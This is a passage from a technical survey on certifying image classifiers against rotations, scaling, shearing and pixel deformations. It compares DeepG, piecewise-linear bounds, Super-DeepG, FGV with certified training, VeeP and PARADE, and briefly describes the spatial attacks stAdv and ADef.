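On the convolutional network, the piecewise bounds at least doubled the verified share for every transformation. They also reduced the average time for rotation from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the solver needed less searching to reach a proof, even though it had more constraints. On the two-layer network they made little difference. Batten and colleagues give two reasons. The ranges were so small that the pixel curves were nearly straight, and a tighter input set helps more in a deeper network, where looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

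### Separating the bounds from the verifier

All the results in the table above come from the same verifier, so the differences are due to the bounds. The published DeepG results used DeepPoly instead of VENUS, so a comparison with them changes both the verifier and the bounds. Batten and colleagues ran VENUS with both kinds of bound, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. In this test they divided the parameter box, as DeepG does.

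| Dataset and transformation | DeepG with DeepPoly (%) | Single lines with VENUS (%) | Piecewise lines with VENUS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 54.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

These rates correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of the 98 correctly classified MNIST images. VENUS, together with the limits on pixel values, therefore adds three images, and the extra lines add two. On CIFAR-10, the verifier accounts for 10.8 of the 11.8 points gained. The extra lines matter much less here than in the test with undivided ranges because a curve bends less within a small box.

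The percentages in the CIFAR-10 comparison may not all be based on the same number of images. DeepG discards misclassified images, which would leave about 70 of 100 at this network's accuracy of 68.5 per cent. Each image would then count for 1.4 points, but a rise from 65.0 to 66.0 per cent requires at least about 90 images.

### Counterexamples that no transformation produces

In the shearing test on the two-layer network, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80 per cent of the images when it used single lines, and proved 26 per cent robust when it used piecewise lines. Those shares add up to 106 per cent, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images with a reported counterexample under single lines were proved robust under piecewise lines. The proof covers every real sheared image, so the counterexamples for those three must be images that shearing cannot produce.

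As in the earlier two-pixel example, such images arise because the relaxation lets the pixels vary independently within their bounds. A counterexample is a parameter value κ together with pixel values that the bounds allow at κ. To test it, one can generate the real transformed image at κ and run the network on it. If the network misclassifies that image, the failure is real. If not, the property stays undecided, because the network may still fail at another κ. Batten and colleagues call their counterexamples valid but do not describe this test, so the counterexample columns are not a count of unsafe images.

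For the six-layer network, counterexamples for rotation instead rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Tighter bounds leave less room for counterexamples, so the share probably rose only because the solver completed more of its searches within 30 minutes.

### Super-DeepG's search for the best line

Super-DeepG goes back to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and replaces DeepG's two iterative steps, the linear program and the branch-and-bound search. Neither step suits a graphics processor, which is fast when it can apply the same fixed sequence of operations to many pixels at once.

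To replace the linear program, Cohen and colleagues use their proof that the best lower line touches at least one sample. Suppose there are P samples, with parameter values θ₁ to θ_P and pixel values g₁ to g_P, and the line touches sample p. Only its slope A remains to be chosen. For the line to stay on or below another sample k, A must satisfy

A ≤ (gₖ − gₚ)/(θₖ − θₚ) if θₖ > θₚ, and A ≥ (gₖ − gₚ)/(θₖ − θₚ) if θₖ < θₚ.

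The samples to the right of p therefore set an upper limit on A, and those to the left a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no line through p works. Otherwise, the average gap between the samples and the line is

ḡ − gₚ − A(θ̄ − θₚ),

where ḡ and θ̄ are the averages over all samples. This expression is linear in A, so its minimum is at one end of the allowed interval. If θₚ is below the average θ̄, the best slope is the upper limit, and if θₚ is above it, the lower limit. The program does this for every sample and keeps the line with the smallest average gap. The paper's printed formula has these two cases the wrong way round: for the leftmost sample, it takes the maximum over an empty set.

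In DeepG's running example, Balunović and colleagues drew five samples with an average angle of 0.38 and pixel values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.

| Line through the sample at | Lower limit on slope | Upper limit on slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | −0.90 | slope −0.90 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −1.06 | impossible |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −1.60 | impossible |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.75 | impossible |
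| 0.7 | −0.90 | none | slope −0.90 |

Both possible cases give the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which is the one DeepG's linear program found.

With d parameters, at least one best lower bound touches d + 1 samples that do not all lie in a common lower-dimensional plane. The program tries every set of d + 1 samples, solves a small linear system for each, and rejects any result that rises above another sample. For translation, which has two parameters, ten samples give 120 sets, but a thousand would give 166 million. Cohen and colleagues found that a few samples are enough. For MNIST rotations in 6-degree boxes, using more than ten samples brought no major improvement.

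### A uniform mesh instead of branch and bound

To make the fitted line sound, Super-DeepG needs a lower limit on the residual r(θ), which is the pixel value minus the line. Suppose the box has width W and r has Lipschitz constant L. The program divides the box into N equal cells and computes r at the centre of each one. No point is farther than W/(2N) from the centre of its cell, so r cannot fall below its value at that centre by more than LW/(2N). The correction

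δ = (smallest r at any centre) − LW/(2N)

is therefore a lower limit on r over the whole box, and adding it to the line makes the line sound.

The smallest value at the centres is never below the true minimum of r. The correction therefore lowers the line by at most LW/(2N) more than necessary. To keep this excess within DeepG's tolerance ε, the program needs

N ≥ LW/(2ε).

A smaller N gives a looser but still sound bound. For MNIST rotation, Cohen and colleagues used the largest slope limit they observed at any pixel of the test images, about 29 per radian. With 1-degree boxes (0.0175 radians) and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 253 cells. Their table lists 247, apparently because they rounded the box width to 0.017.

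The seven-pixel image shows the effect of N. For the fitted line 0.6 + 0.2s over shifts from −2 to 2, L is 0.9. With one cell, the residual at the centre is 0.4, so the correction is 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. With four cells, the smallest residual at a centre is −0.45, so the correction is −0.45 − 0.45 = −0.9, which is the true minimum.

Branch and bound would usually evaluate far fewer points than the mesh, because it concentrates on the parts of the box where the violation could be large. But each of its steps depends on the previous ones, while a graphics processor can evaluate all the mesh points together. In practice, Super-DeepG also computes a separate slope limit for each cell, which tightens the correction.

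The bounds are sound only if these slope limits are high enough. Super-DeepG computes the limits with code from Batten and colleagues. Durand and colleagues made corrections to that code, including adding omitted points where the slope might be steepest.

### Speed and certified rates

Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG as a layer placed before the network in auto_LiRPA, an open-source verification library that includes CROWN. They compared it with DeepG on DeepG's networks. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100, counting misclassified images as not certified. Ranges extend equally in both directions.

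| Dataset and transformation | Box width | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 1° | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 6° | 86 | 86 | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, translation 1 pixel each way | 0.2 | 98 | 98 | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 1° | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
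| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 1% | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 2% | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.71 |

The largest speed-up, from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds, is a factor of 526. It combines the new method with a change of hardware, because DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a data-centre graphics card. The experiment did not separate their effects. In the 6-degree test, where both systems used 1,000 samples, Super-DeepG was only 42 times faster. Reducing the samples to ten cut its time from 1.14 to 0.13 seconds with no loss of certified images.

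For CIFAR-10 scaling, Super-DeepG certified six more images than DeepG. The mesh may have given a tighter correction than DeepG's search, but the two systems also used different verifiers, so we cannot attribute the difference to the bounds alone.

Cohen and colleagues also ran tests on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, using a network not trained for geometric robustness. The network classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly.

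| Transformation | Certified images | Share of correctly classified images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5° | 18 | 31% | 3.73 |
| Scaling 2% | 36 | 61% | 4.34 |
| Shearing 2% | 48 | 81% | 3.16 |

The rotation test split 10 degrees into 500 boxes of 0.02 degrees, which would be impractical at DeepG's speed. Cohen and colleagues state that neither DeepG nor the piecewise-linear method scales to this dataset. They report no attacks, so it is unclear how many of the 41 correctly classified images that were not certified under rotation are unsafe.

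### More lines or smaller boxes

Both methods have results for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, on DeepG's network. Cohen and colleagues could not run the piecewise-linear code because it depends on a mixed-integer verifier, so they took its figures from the paper by Batten and colleagues. Batten and colleagues exclude the two images that the network misclassifies before any rotation, but Super-DeepG's main results include them. The same 86 certified images are therefore 87.8 per cent of the total in the paper by Batten and colleagues and 86 per cent in Super-DeepG's main results.

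| Method | Box width | Certified, out of all 100 | Certified, out of 98 correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise lines with VENUS | 6° | 91 | 92.9% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG, 1,000 samples, 14,500 cells | 6° | 86 | 87.8% | 1.14 |
| Super-DeepG, 1,000 samples, 14,500 cells | 1° | 98 | 100% | 8.54 |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples, 250 cells | 1° | 98 | 100% | 0.40 |

With 6-degree boxes, the piecewise-linear method certifies five more images. Most of that lead probably comes from VENUS, which certified 89 images with single lines. With 1-degree boxes, Super-DeepG certifies every image that the network classifies correctly, so a tighter bound could not certify any more.

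The 6-degree figure is somewhat uncertain. Batten and colleagues write that they solved this case as ten 3-degree problems, which would cover only 30 of the 60 degrees, while Cohen and colleagues assume boxes of 6 degrees. The running times are also not directly comparable, because Batten and colleagues used a 28-core processor and no graphics card, and it is unclear whether their 28.3 seconds includes computing the bounds. When Durand and colleagues reran the original method on a laptop, computing the bounds for one MNIST image took about 88 seconds, even for a single 5-degree range.

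For a transformation with one parameter, these results favour small boxes and single lines. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number of verifier runs, and the advantage of extra lines disappears as the curves inside the boxes become straighter. With d parameters, halving every side multiplies the runs by 2ᵈ, and a mesh with N cells per side has Nᵈ cells in each box. At 250 cells per side, four parameters would need about 3.9 billion cells per box. Translation is the only transformation with more than one parameter in Super-DeepG's tests. They omit combinations such as scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together, the hardest case in DeepG's main experiment.

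## Splitting the parameter range, and training for certification

Smaller boxes make every kind of bound tighter, but the number of boxes needed depends on the number of transformation parameters. Covering rotations of up to 30 degrees either way in 1-degree pieces takes 60 boxes. Splitting each of four parameter ranges into ten parts gives 10⁴ = 10,000 boxes. A norm ball has one parameter per pixel value, so halving every range for an MNIST digit would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Splitting the whole input set is therefore practical for rotations and shifts but not for norm balls.

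Linear bounds gain more from a smaller box than interval bounds do. Suppose a pixel has the value θ² and the box ends at θ = 1. If the box is 0.1 wide, the pixel's interval is 0.19 wide and the best pair of parallel lines is 0.0025 apart. If the box is 0.01 wide, the interval is 0.0199 wide and the lines are 0.000025 apart. Making the box ten times narrower therefore makes the interval about ten times tighter and the lines a hundred times tighter, although where the pixel value has a kink, the lines become only ten times tighter. A verifier that uses intervals needs many more boxes, which is practical only if each box takes very little time.

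### FGV: interval bounds on a graphics processor

Yang and colleagues designed the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) for this purpose. It computes an interval for each pixel and then propagates intervals through the network.

A program that handles one new pixel at a time looks up only the original pixels near that pixel's preimage. Their number and position vary, which makes the work hard to run in parallel. FGV instead computes an interval for the bilinear weight of every original pixel in every new pixel. A 28 × 28 image has 784² = 614,656 such weights. Typically more than 99 per cent of them are zero, so FGV stores only the others and their positions. It then multiplies these by the original pixel values and sums the products for each new pixel. The weights are the same for every image, so FGV computes them once per box and uses them for a whole batch.

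An example from the paper scales a 3 × 3 image up or down by at most 2 per cent. The table shows the weights for the new top left pixel.

| Original pixel | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.55 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Top middle | 0.50 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Middle left | 0.53 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Centre | 0.49 | 0 to 0.0004 |

Adding the products gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, but FGV's upper limit is higher because it uses the largest weight for all four pixels at once.

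FGV computed rotation bounds for a batch of 256 MNIST images in 0.0029 seconds, while Semantify-NN's interval algorithm took 33 seconds. FGV's algorithm was about 135 times faster when it processed the images one at a time on a CPU. Processing them as a batch on a GPU made it roughly another 80 times faster.

### How training changes the certified rate

Training affects how many images can be certified, even when the pixel bounds are tight. Balunović and colleagues used DeepG to certify networks trained with six different methods. They certified 12 per cent of images after standard training and 77 per cent after training that combined adversarial pixel noise with randomly transformed images. The higher figure matches their main result for MNIST images shifted by up to two pixels each way.

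None of those methods used the geometric bounds during training, because computing them took too long. FGV is fast enough to run at every training step. Yang and colleagues call the resulting method Certified Geometric Training (CGT). Ideally, the training loss would include every box in the range. CGT instead draws one random parameter value θ for each batch and uses the box from θ − ν to θ + ν. Its loss for an image with correct class y is

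ρ · ℓ(f(x_θ), y) + (1 − ρ) · ℓ(f̂(B_θ), y).

Here x_θ is the image transformed by θ, B_θ is the set of pixel intervals for the box, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to class y. The worst-case scores f̂ combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for the others.

Suppose the transformed image has scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, and the first class is correct. The first loss is 0.07. If the limits over the box allow the correct class's score to fall to 2 and the others to rise to 3 and 1, the worst-case scores are 2, 3 and 1, and the second loss is 1.41. Training can reduce the second loss by raising the true margin or by narrowing the intervals.

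For classifiers, training begins with the ordinary loss alone. The weight ρ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while the box grows from zero to its final size. Yang and colleagues choose that size so that the widest pixel interval in each image is, on average, close to the radii common in norm-ball training.

The next table compares four training methods, using FGV as the verifier for each. IBP training surrounds each transformed image with a norm ball and propagates intervals from that ball. All figures are percentages of the full test set.

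| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST certified, shift 2 pixels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified, rotation 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images only | 99.4 | 0 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| Transformed images and adversarial noise | 99.4 | 0 | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| Transformed images and IBP | 98.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

Compared with training on transformed images alone, CGT lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. The norm-ball version lowers it by 21.5 points on CIFAR-10 and still certifies fewer images than CGT. A norm ball lets every pixel vary by the same amount, but a shift changes some pixels much more than others. In the boxes that CGT used for MNIST shifts, the average pixel interval was 0.041 wide and the widest was 0.334.

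Training with both transformed images and adversarial noise let DeepG certify 77 per cent of images for these MNIST shifts, but the same combination gives zero with FGV, so the network and the verifier have to suit each other.

Larger training boxes usually raise the certified rate and lower accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shears of up to 2 per cent, training with boxes as small as those used for certification gave 73.5 per cent accuracy and a certified rate of 45.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues chose a larger size, which gave 70.1 per cent accuracy and a certified rate of 51.0 per cent. At the largest size they tried, accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent and the certified rate fell slightly to 50.8 per cent.

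### Certifying with hundreds of thousands of boxes

FGV's speed makes very fine splitting possible. The box counts in the table follow from the ranges and box sizes. The last two columns give percentages of all test images (10,000 for CGT and 100 for DeepG), including those the network misclassifies.

| Dataset and transformation | Boxes | Seconds per image, FGV | CGT accuracy | Certified, CGT and FGV | Certified, DeepG |
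|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 240 | 0.00045 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 86 |
| MNIST: shift 2 pixels each way | 6,400 | 0.0090 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 77 |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 3,200 | 0.0048 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 34 |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 16,384 | 0.024 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 10° | 100,000 | 0.465 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 65 |
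| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 64,000 | 0.263 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 640,000 | 2.725 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 43 |

Each box takes only a few millionths of a second. FGV splits some parameters more finely than others. In the four-parameter MNIST test, it used 20 parts for scaling, 80 for rotation, two for contrast and one for brightness.

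The certified rate rises most in that test, from 34 to 92.6 per cent. This shows that a network can be both accurate and certifiable for this combination. Because the network changed along with the verifier, the result does not show whether the images DeepG left undecided were safe on the original network. The rates are closer on CIFAR-10. On the same 100 images that DeepG used, CGT and FGV certified 65 per cent for rotation and 49 per cent for the four-parameter combination.

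Yang and colleagues report that FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG. They ran both on the same machine, but FGV certified networks trained for it and ran in large batches on the graphics processor.

They also trained networks on Tiny ImageNet. A large network, WideResNet, reached 32.2 per cent accuracy and a certified rate of 17.4 per cent for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Its accuracy and certified rate were 33.1 and 21.3 per cent for scaling by 2 per cent, and 35.5 and 25.7 per cent for shearing by 2 per cent.

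### Bounding a steering angle

The driving experiment uses road scenes from a dataset released by Udacity. The network takes a 66 × 200 pixel colour image and predicts a steering angle rather than a class, so FGV computes a range that contains the predicted angle for every rotation of the image by up to 2 degrees. It finds a range for each box and takes the smallest interval that contains all of these ranges. During training, the worst-case term of the loss is the average squared error at the two ends of the predicted range.

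| Training method | Average error | Certified average error | Average width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images only | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Transformed images and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The certified error is the average error at whichever end of the range makes it larger. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, gave the most accurate network. CGT gave a more accurate network than training on transformed images alone, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the intervals also reducing overfitting.

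A certified range of 180 degrees covers every possible prediction, so it gives no information about how the network behaves. FGV's intervals are too loose to distinguish a steady network from an erratic one, so the other two networks may be nearly as steady under rotation as the one trained with CGT. The certificates also apply only to single images and don't show whether a car steered by the network would stay on the road.

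### FGV against Super-DeepG

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues compared FGV with Super-DeepG, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. For networks trained with CGT, they adjusted Super-DeepG's box size until its certified rate roughly matched FGV's, then compared running times.

| CGT network and transformation | Box width, FGV | Box width, Super-DeepG | Certified, FGV (%) | Certified, Super-DeepG (%) | Seconds, FGV | Seconds, Super-DeepG |
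|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0.25° | 2° | 94.2 | 94.3 | 0.0020 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 0.0002° | 0.0125° | 63.2 | 63.1 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 0.001° | 0.08° | 13.1 | 13.0 | 0.79 | 1.28 |

The experiment deliberately matched the rates, so it does not show the most that either tool could certify. Super-DeepG needed far fewer boxes but took longer on each, so the two tools' total times on CIFAR-10 were nearly equal.

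The results differ much more on networks trained without CGT. The table gives FGV's best rate over several box sizes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from DeepG, and the Tiny ImageNet network comes from the 2024 verification competition.

| Network and transformation | Correct before transformation | Certified, FGV | Certified, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98 | 70 | 98 |
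| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74 | 23 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79 | 24 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 72 | 23 | 69 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 59 | 10 | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling 2% | 59 | 35 | 36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing 2% | 59 | 47 | 48 |

For CIFAR-10 rotation, FGV certified 6 of 100 images with boxes 0.002 degrees wide, 19 with boxes of 0.0002 degrees and 23 with boxes of 0.00002 degrees. Reducing the width to 0.000002 degrees raised the number of boxes to ten million and the time to 443 seconds per image, but the rate stayed at 23 per cent. Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent with 1-degree boxes in 1.9 seconds.

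The cause of this plateau is unknown, and neither paper explains it. Cohen and colleagues say FGV is generally loose because it bounds each operation separately and propagates intervals, but in theory both kinds of looseness should disappear as the boxes shrink. The 23 per cent rate is not a limit for all networks trained with adversarial noise, since Yang and colleagues certified 38.8 per cent with FGV on one they had trained themselves. For scaling and shearing on Tiny ImageNet, FGV came within one image of Super-DeepG. Its rotation result there may not be a plateau, because the next smaller box size exhausted the processor's memory.

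The Tiny ImageNet results also cast doubt on the value of CGT when tighter bounds are available. Super-DeepG certified 36 per cent of images for scaling and 48 per cent for shearing on a network with no geometric training, while FGV certified 21.3 and 25.7 per cent on a WideResNet trained with CGT. The comparison is rough because the networks and the numbers of test images differ. For combinations of four or five parameters, the evidence for FGV is better, because Super-DeepG was tested on at most two.

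### Choosing box sizes during the proof

All these experiments divide the range into equal boxes. The proof fails if the boxes are too wide and takes longer than necessary if they are too narrow. Branch and bound adapts the width by starting with the whole range and halving every box where the proof fails, but it can spend a long time on boxes that are too wide. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) describes VeeP, which predicts a good width for each box from the results for earlier ones.

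With one parameter, VeeP starts at the unchanged image and works outwards. It fits two curves to recent results. One predicts the verifier's lower bound on the margin for a box of width δ, in the form a + b · exp(cδ). The other predicts the proof's speed, which is the certified width divided by the running time, in the form k · δ · exp(−mδ). VeeP then picks the width with the highest predicted speed among those whose predicted margin is positive.

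Suppose the margin curve is 2 − 0.5 · exp(100δ) and m is 50. The speed is highest at δ = 1/50 = 0.02, but the margin curve reaches zero at δ = (ln 4)/100 ≈ 0.0139. VeeP therefore chooses a width slightly below 0.0139.

A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier still has to prove the property for the chosen box. After a failure, VeeP tries smaller widths, down to 0.00001. If that also fails, it stops and assumes that the network misclassifies an image in the box, although loose bounds could also have caused the failure.

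Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. For each image, the target was the smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification. Most tests had a 90-minute time limit. The table gives averages over 14 combinations of network and transformation, with 50 images each.

| Splitting method | Share of the target range certified | Minutes |
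|---|---|---|
| Equal boxes | 73% | 62 |
| Branch and bound | 74% | 54 |
| VeeP | 96% | 29 |

The choice of method mattered little for easy cases such as brightness on a small MNIST network, where all three methods certified at least 98 per cent of the range. It mattered more with two parameters, as with brightness and contrast together on CIFAR-10, where VeeP certified 96 per cent, branch and bound 49 and equal boxes 30.

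In a separate test without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than branch and bound and 10.2 times faster than equal boxes. It took 1.2 times as long as an idealised method given the best width in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen did not test rotation or any other transformation that moves pixels. VeeP relies on neighbouring boxes behaving alike, and it is not yet known how well this holds when preimages keep crossing into new interpolation cells.

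### Regions that contain only misclassified images

When a proof of robustness fails, a verifier can sometimes prove instead that a particular wrong class has the highest score throughout a box. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents PARADE, a system that searches for such regions.

PARADE runs an attack to collect parameter values that make the network choose the wrong class, then fits a box around them. This box usually also contains some correctly classified images. DeepG bounds the pixel values, and the verifier returns a linear lower bound L on the wrong class's lead over the other classes. If L is positive throughout the box, the network is proven to choose the wrong class everywhere in it. Otherwise, PARADE uses L to trim the box and repeats the check.

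For example, suppose the box contains angles from 0 to 10 degrees and L = 0.2θ − 1. The lowest value of L is −1, at θ = 0. Trimming the box to angles of at least 5 degrees would complete the proof at once, but might discard more than necessary, because the verifier's bounds get tighter in a smaller box. PARADE can instead require only L ≥ −0.65, which keeps angles from 1.75 to 10 degrees, and then compute a new L. With several parameters, PARADE looks for the trimmed box with the largest volume.

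Dimitrov and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and transformation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with three or four parameters. The attack succeeded for 392 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and PARADE found a certified region for 356 of them. A baseline that split the initial box more finely but did not trim it found regions for 33, given roughly as much time or more. PARADE needed two boxes per region, against 16 to 40 for the baseline, and took between 6 and 25 minutes on average.

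The paper reports that one group of CIFAR-10 regions typically contains more than 10⁵⁹⁹ misclassified images. Most of these cannot be transformed versions of the original, because three parameters stored as 64-bit numbers have at most about 10⁵⁸ combinations, and each gives one image. The 10⁵⁹⁹ figure comes from counting pixel combinations within DeepG's relaxation. The proof covers those as well, but the size of the parameter box is a better guide to the range of rotation, scaling or shearing over which the misclassification persists.

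Sampling a region can also miss parts of it that a proof would cover. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an earlier sampling method and accepted a region if at least 90 per cent of its sampled images fooled the network. The method found 24 regions, in which an average of 95.5 per cent of sampled images did so. They then sampled a small box in the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the images fooled the network, and in nine of those, none did.

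PARADE's certified regions do not cover every failure, so parameter values outside them may be safe or unsafe. The method also depends on an attack to find a starting point. Dimitrov and colleagues note that the certification techniques PARADE relies on do not yet scale to datasets such as ImageNet.

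## Deformations that move each pixel separately

A vector-field deformation moves each pixel by its own horizontal and vertical displacement, so it has twice as many parameters as the image has pixels, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting is therefore impractical, as it is for norm balls.

The new pixel at (i, j) takes the original image's value at (i, j) + τ(i, j), where τ is the vector field. If that point falls between pixels, its value is computed by bilinear interpolation. Rotations and shifts are special cases in which one or two numbers determine all the displacements.

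### The attacks that came first

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for a displacement field that makes a network choose a wrong class while moving neighbouring pixels in nearly the same way. Their attack, stAdv, minimises the sum of two terms. The first falls as the network's score for the wrong class rises relative to its scores for the other classes, and the second adds up the differences between the displacements of adjacent pixels. The attack fooled ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on at least 98.8 per cent of images. In a separate test, 93 people saw original ImageNet-style pictures beside their deformed versions for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the deformed version 47 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the difference.

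The smoothness term is only a penalty, so stAdv sets no fixed limit on how far a pixel may move and gives a verifier no definite set of images to check. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) measures a deformation by the largest distance any pixel moves. Its attack approximates the wrong class's lead as a linear function of the displacements and solves for a small field that brings the lead to zero. It then smooths the field, deforms the image and repeats until the network's answer changes. The table covers images that the network classified correctly, and an attack counts as a success only if no pixel moved more than three pixels.

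| Network | Success rate | Average largest displacement, in pixels | Average largest change in a pixel's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 99.9% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, second network | 99.5% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.9% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, displacements of little more than half a pixel were enough. They changed brightness by about 25 times the norm-ball radius of 2/255, which Alaifari and colleagues give as common for that dataset.

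Training against pixel noise has had mixed results. It cut ADef's success rate on the two MNIST networks to 6.7 and 20.4 per cent, while training on ADef's own deformations helped less, leaving 54.2 and 45.1 per cent. But stAdv succeeded on 28 to 50 per cent of images against networks trained on pixel noise, perhaps because it has no displacement limit. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained against noise of limited Euclidean size classified only 5.3 per cent of images correctly under stAdv. Training on stAdv raised this to 69.8 per cent.

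### The allowed displacements and the range of one pixel

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) gave the first deterministic certificates. No pixel may move farther than δ. To keep the deformation smooth, the displacements of two pixels that are next to each other in a row or column may differ by at most γ in each direction. A shift of the whole image has γ = 0, because every pixel moves identically, and setting γ = ∞ removes the smoothness limit. Deformations may not move a pixel's preimage outside the image, so no padding rule is needed.

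The points a pixel can reach form a square, a disc or a diamond around it, depending on the distance measure. Most of the experiments use the square, where the horizontal and vertical displacements each lie between −δ and δ. Within one interpolation cell, the pixel's value has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the two displacements, so its smallest and largest values over a rectangle occur at the corners.

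Suppose a pixel and its eight neighbours have these values:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With δ = 0.5, the reachable square overlaps four cells, and these overlaps have nine distinct corners in total. At each corner, the pixel takes either one original value or the average of two or four.

| Preimage | Half a pixel left | No horizontal move | Half a pixel right |
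|---|---|---|---|
| Half a pixel up | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| No vertical move | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Half a pixel down | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The pixel can take exactly the values from 0.15 to 0.70. In an area of uniform brightness, the range would shrink to a single value, so the deformation mostly changes pixels near edges.

The diamond needs a little more work because the value along a slanted side is quadratic and can peak between the corners. The disc requires solving a polynomial equation of degree four. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate roots could make the bounds unsound, and say they solve the equation analytically. However, the method they name, Durand–Kerner, is iterative and numerical, so soundness for the disc depends on its rounding and stopping errors.

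When the pixels of a greyscale image move independently, with no smoothness limit, interval bounds include no impossible images, whereas for rotation they include a great many. Each pixel can reach every value in its range regardless of the others, so each image within the bounds has a vector field that produces it. On a colour image, the three values of a pixel share one displacement, and the bounds do include impossible combinations. Ruoss and colleagues tried to measure how loose the bounds are by sampling 10,000 vector fields with δ = 1. The sampled ranges covered 98.8 per cent of the computed ones on CIFAR-10 and 99.1 per cent on MNIST. But the computed range of each individual colour value is exact, so comparing ranges cannot reveal the impossible combinations.

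### What a smoothness limit rules out

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the smoothness limit with two adjacent pixels. Their numbers fit an image in which every row is 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The second pixel, x₁, and the third, x₂, have horizontal displacements v₁ and v₂, each between −0.5 and 0.5, so x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.75.

These ranges, taken separately, allow both pixels to be 0.25. That happens only if x₁ takes its value from half a pixel to its right and x₂ from half a pixel to its left, which are the same point in the original image. The two displacements differ by 1, so a limit of γ = 0.25 rules this out.

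The limit applies to displacements, but the network receives pixel values, so the verifier needs bounds that connect them. The third pixel is exactly 0.5 + 0.5v₂, and the second is at most 0.125 + 0.25v₁. Subtracting gives

x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.375 + 0.5v₂ − 0.25v₁.

Without the smoothness constraint, the right-hand side is smallest at v₂ = −0.5 and v₁ = 0.5, where it is zero. With γ = 0.25, v₁ can be at most −0.25 when v₂ is −0.5, so the minimum rises.

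| Method | Lower limit on x₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 0 |
| Linear bounds, no smoothness limit | 0 |
| Linear bounds, γ = 0.25 | 0.1875 |
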